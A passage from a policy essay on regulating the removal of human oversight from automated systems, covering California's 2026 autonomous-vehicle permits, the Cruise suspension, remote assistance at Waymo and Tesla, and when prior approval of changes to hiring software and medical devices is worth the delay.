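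California tightened its phased approval process for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. According to the Department of Motor Vehicles' announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for light vehicles, or 500,000 for heavy ones. It must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

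The mileage alone is weak evidence about severe crashes. If a car drives 50,000 miles without a fatal crash, the 3/n rule supports an upper bound of about one fatal crash per 17,000 miles. People in the United States drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death. A company would need about 240 million miles without a fatal crash to support a rate that low, and those miles would be relevant only while the software stayed much the same. The 50,000 miles are more useful for finding common problems, such as cars that stop in intersections, so most of the argument about rare ones has to come from the safety case.

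The rules also provide for human control after a company has its permit. Companies must answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. Local emergency officials can order cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. If problems appear, the DMV can restrict the size of a company's fleet, its speeds, or the places and weather in which it operates. Inside Global Tech reports that since July 2026 police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond.

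### How Cruise lost its driverless permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had completed all three stages by 2023 and was running a robotaxi service in San Francisco. On 2 October that year, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment with immediate effect. It said the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had at first shown it video of the collision but not of the car dragging the woman. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with officials, sometimes over a poor connection, without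 pointing out the dragging.

Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the suspension returned it to the first stage. The separate permits made this easy, because the DMV could require safety drivers again without ending all testing. Regaining the driverless permits was much harder. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country within days of the suspension, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had regained them.

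The case supports outside control, since the DMV acted when it no longer trusted the company's account. It also shows a limit, because the DMV had allowed Cruise to carry the public without drivers, and after the crash it still needed Cruise's own recordings to learn what had happened.

### Human supervision at Waymo and Tesla in 2026

Waymo runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. Its cars have no driver, but they can ask a remote worker for help with a confusing situation. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that these workers answer the cars' questions but don't continuously monitor the cars, and that a car can use or reject their advice.

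In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The cars gave over 400,000 rides a week, so even if every assistant were busy all the time, each ride would receive less than two minutes of attention on average. An assistant therefore can't replace a safety driver. For most of the journey no human is involved, and the car's software determines when to bring in an assistant.

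This arrangement works only if the car detects that it needs help. If it misreads a situation with high confidence, it won't send a request. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad, but a fast connection helps only after the car has sent a request.

Some Waymo workers in the United States have limited direct control over the company's cars. They can prompt a stopped car to move a short distance at 2 mph to clear a traffic lane, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo told Congress that it had never used this capability outside training.

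The level of human supervision in Tesla's ride services varies by state. Its robotaxi service started in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat. In January 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that some cars had begun carrying passengers without one. In California, Tesla began 2026 with a permit for testing with a driver but neither of the driverless permits, and its ride service there kept a person in the driver's seat. A company can therefore use similar technology in different control modes in two states, even if the technology is equally safe in both.

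In February 2026, Senator Ed Markey asked Tesla, Waymo and five other companies about their remote assistants. In the resulting report, Markey's office (2026) argues that a car with nobody inside to take over needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a safety driver. The office also found a "patchwork of safety practices" across the industry. Markey has called for federal oversight, partly because some of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

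California's new rules require licences, training and, where applicable, permits for remote staff. The rules would be stronger if companies also had to publish how often their cars needed help but did not signal for it.

### How the three systems compare

| | EU hiring software | US medical devices | Driverless cars in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence demanded | Documents showing that the system meets the Act's requirements; no fixed error rate | Data showing that the device is safe and effective for its intended use | 50,000 test miles at each phase for light vehicles, and a safety case |
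| Who decides | The provider, or a deployer that has become one | The FDA; the manufacturer for changes within an authorised plan | The DMV, and a second agency for paid rides |
| Speed | As fast as the provider completes its assessment | Usually months for a new application; much faster within a plan | The time needed for both test phases, plus the DMV's review |
| Reversal | The company can restore the recruiter; authorities can intervene later | The manufacturer can restore an authorised version or withdraw the device | The DMV can restrict or suspend a permit immediately |

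The differences in speed are smaller than they look. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) application within 90 days and a De Novo request within 150, not counting time spent waiting for the company. Twenty cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover California's 50,000 miles in 25 days. When a change removes a person, collecting good evidence will often take longer than the official review, and a careful company would need that evidence anyway.

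As at the refund desk, a change is easy to reverse only if people are ready to take the work back. If the retailer switches off automatic rejection, it should also contact the applicants the software wrongly rejected, who may have taken other jobs. California can stop driverless trips in a day, but passengers lose their transport and the company may lose its business.

### Whether companies should need permission

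The main objection to prior approval is that it delays improvements. CERRE warns that if the EU defines a substantial modification too broadly, companies may avoid improving their systems for fear of another assessment. A vendor that finds that its hiring software underrates older applicants should be able to correct it quickly, because more people receive unfair scores with every week of delay.

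An illustrative calculation shows when the delay is worth it. Suppose eye-screening software examines 20,000 people with serious disease each year and misses 13% of them. A new version should miss only 10%, but there is a chance it will miss 20% in practice. Approval takes five months and always identifies a bad version. Without approval, the manufacturer would take the same five months to notice the problem.

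| | Effect over five months |
|---|---|
| Delaying a good version | 250 more people missed |
| Releasing a bad version | 583 more people missed |

If p is the chance that the new version is bad, waiting is worthwhile when

p × 583 > (1 − p) × 250,

which means that p must exceed about 30%. A manufacturer that has followed a sound validation method should be able to get the risk well below that, so approval for every update would do more harm than good. This is a strong argument for the FDA's plans, which let the agency examine the method once instead of every result.

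The argument is weaker when a company wants to remove a person. The old evidence includes that person's corrections, so unexpected failures are more likely, and nobody is left to catch the mistakes. More autonomy can still help people. A driverless car may save lives if it is safer than the human drivers it replaces, and autonomous screening at a family doctor's may reach patients who never see an eye specialist. But a company that claims such a benefit should be able to support it with a trial of the system without the person.

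The company also shouldn't be the only judge of that trial. It earns money when the system launches, while passengers, patients and applicants bear much of the risk. OpenAI had the same conflict of interest when it judged its own repairs before restoring its models' access. Companies should have to produce the evidence because they know their systems better than any regulator does, but that knowledge doesn't justify letting them set the pass mark, choose the cases and announce the result.

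An outside regulator can still make the wrong decision, as California arguably did with Cruise. It may lack engineers or depend on data that the company selects. Approval is worth the delay only if the regulator can check the evidence and investigate failures independently. The EU's procedure for hiring tools is weak because it adds the work of a new assessment without an independent check. A better rule for automatic rejection of applicants would let vendors correct scoring errors under a plan agreed in advance, but require a notified body to examine the test results before anyone removes the recruiter from the decision.

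Restoring human control should never have to wait for outside approval. CERRE describes the EU's definition of a substantial modification as neutral about the direction of a change, so a company might worry that adding a human approval step also requires a new assessment. Providers can avoid this by assessing the more cautious modes at the start and including them in the technical documentation. If the hiring software then begins rejecting good applicants, the retailer can put its recruiters back in charge at once.
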